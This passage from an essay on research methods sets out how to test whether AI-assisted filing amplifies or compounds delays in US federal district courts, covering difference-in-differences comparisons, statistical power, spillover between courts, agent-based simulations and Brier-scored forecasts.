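| Large backlog, hard filing | 60% | 63% | +3 points |
| Large backlog, easy filing | 60% | 73% | +13 points |

Easy filing adds 4 points in courts with small backlogs and 10 in those with large ones, so amplification accounts for the 6-point difference. Subtracting the change in hard-filing courts removes the effect of anything that affected both kinds of court equally, such as a national rise in debt. Debt would still bias the estimate if it grew faster around the easy-filing courts with large backlogs, so researchers should adjust for missed loan payments in each district. They could test whether the enforcement cuts explain the pattern by checking whether it already existed at the end of 2024. Leaving out 2020 and 2021 excludes the worst of the pandemic, though some courts may still have been catching up afterwards.

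A few unusual courts could also distort the result. The Northern District of Florida received 196,000 self-represented filings in the 2020 fiscal year, over 1,400 times its normal number, because of a mass lawsuit. In Vermont, much of the recent rise comes from a group of immigration litigants who chose to file there. Researchers should decide how to treat such courts before they see how that choice affects the result.

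With 94 courts in equal groups, and changes that vary by about 5 points between similar courts, the standard error of the interaction is about 2.1 points. The study would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true interaction of 6 points, but only about a 30 per cent chance of detecting one of 3 points. Finding no interaction would therefore be evidence against severe amplification but would not rule out a milder form.

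Testing the gradual view requires a longer comparison. If weak courts slowed down in 2024 but recovered by 2028, prior weakness would have made the damage worse, but the courts would still have adapted in time. If the gap between weak and sound courts kept growing, that would count against the gradual view.

### A second stress and a neighbouring court

To test compounding, researchers need a second stress that arrives for reasons unrelated to AI. The loss of a judge is a good candidate. Some judges might retire because of the extra work, but researchers can use judges' ages to predict many departures.

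Suppose delays rise by 2 points in courts with neither stress, 6 points in courts with only easy filing, 5 points in courts that only lose a judge, and 15 points in courts with both. Easy filing adds 4 points to the baseline of 2 and losing a judge adds 3, so an additive null model predicts a rise of 9 points in courts with both. The other 6 points are evidence of compounding. These courts should have had similar backlogs before 2022, because otherwise the result could be amplification instead.

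To test whether the two stresses compound more in weak courts, researchers would have to split the sample into eight groups, which would double the standard error again. If this further interaction were half the size of the first, detecting it would take another 16 times as many courts, or 256 times as many as detecting the average effect. The seven failure modes that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe have 128 possible combinations of presence and absence, more than there are district courts, so researchers can't test them all together with this method. They can test one pair, chosen beforehand because they had a reason to expect an interaction.

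Spillover between courts should be tested for, and it can also bias the main comparison. Federal judges can sit temporarily in other districts, so an overloaded court may borrow a judge from a quieter neighbour. Suppose that delays would have risen by 10 points in the overloaded court and 2 in the neighbour without the loan, but with it the rises might be 8 and 4. The difference falls from 8 points to 4, so researchers using the neighbour as their comparison court would underestimate the damage by half.

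Researchers can test whether delays spread between courts by looking only at courts where filing is still hard. If delays do spread, courts that normally lend judges to a court flooded with filings should slow down more than courts that lend to a quiet one, and only after the flood begins. The two groups need similar backlogs and local conditions, because neighbouring courts may suffer from the same recession. If courts with no such links slow down just as much, a common cause is the better explanation.

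Looking for effects in a different kind of public body would be a stronger test of a cascade. Appeals courts, for example, receive cases from district courts, but each serves a whole region, so there are only about a dozen to compare. Researchers would probably have to trace individual cases to see whether rushed decisions led to more appeals.

### Simulations and forecasts

Some claims have no comparison group because there is only one world economy and one civilisation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose simulating institutions with AI agents that play citizens and officials. They want to measure the load at which a system fails, how the range of opinions changes when most people use the same model, and how much harder a false belief becomes to correct the longer a chatbot has reinforced it.

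A simulation can show that a mechanism would be enough to cause a collapse under certain assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. Running it more times makes its results more precise but doesn't provide more evidence about the world.

Designers can check a simulation by having it predict data they haven't used. For example, they could build a simulated court system from data up to 2022, then compare its predictions for each court in 2024 and 2025 with the official records. The predictions should also be more accurate than a forecast that continues the earlier trend. Success would support the simulation only for loads close to those it was tested on, and a collapse would lie far outside that range.

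Simulation is more dependable for planning a study. Before collecting any data, researchers can generate a thousand simulated sets of court records in which the harm to weak courts is 6 points larger, and count how often their method detects the difference. If it does so in only 300, they need a better design.

Dated forecasts can at least be checked against real outcomes. For example, supporters of two views could each give a probability that the gap in delays between large-backlog and small-backlog courts will widen by at least 5 points by 30 September 2028. These forecasts are often graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the gap widens that much, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

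| Forecaster | Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of amplification | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Supporter of the gradual view | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |

One forecast is weak evidence, since events with a 20 per cent chance happen fairly often. Forecasts for 20 courts would not be much better if one national event could determine all the outcomes, so forecasters should cover different institutions and countries. They also need to choose events they disagree about. Everyone in this debate might expect more AI-written claims, in which case a correct forecast of an increase would not support one view over another.

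A correct forecast also doesn't show what caused the outcome. Courts with large backlogs might fall further behind because of budget cuts, and the supporter of amplification would still be credited with a correct forecast. Forecasters can reduce this problem by making their forecasts conditional. For instance, a forecast might apply only if Congress neither cuts the courts' budget nor adds judges, and be cancelled otherwise.

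For the largest claims, forecasters have to score intermediate steps, because a forecast of permanent collapse can't be checked early enough to be useful. Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 includes mass unemployment, widespread surveillance and growing distrust, all of which people could measure by 2030. Her supporters could state now how much worse they expect each to be by then. But these problems could all get worse without compounding, so her supporters would also have to predict that countries with several of them will recover more slowly from an ordinary blackout or cyberattack than the problems' separate effects would suggest.
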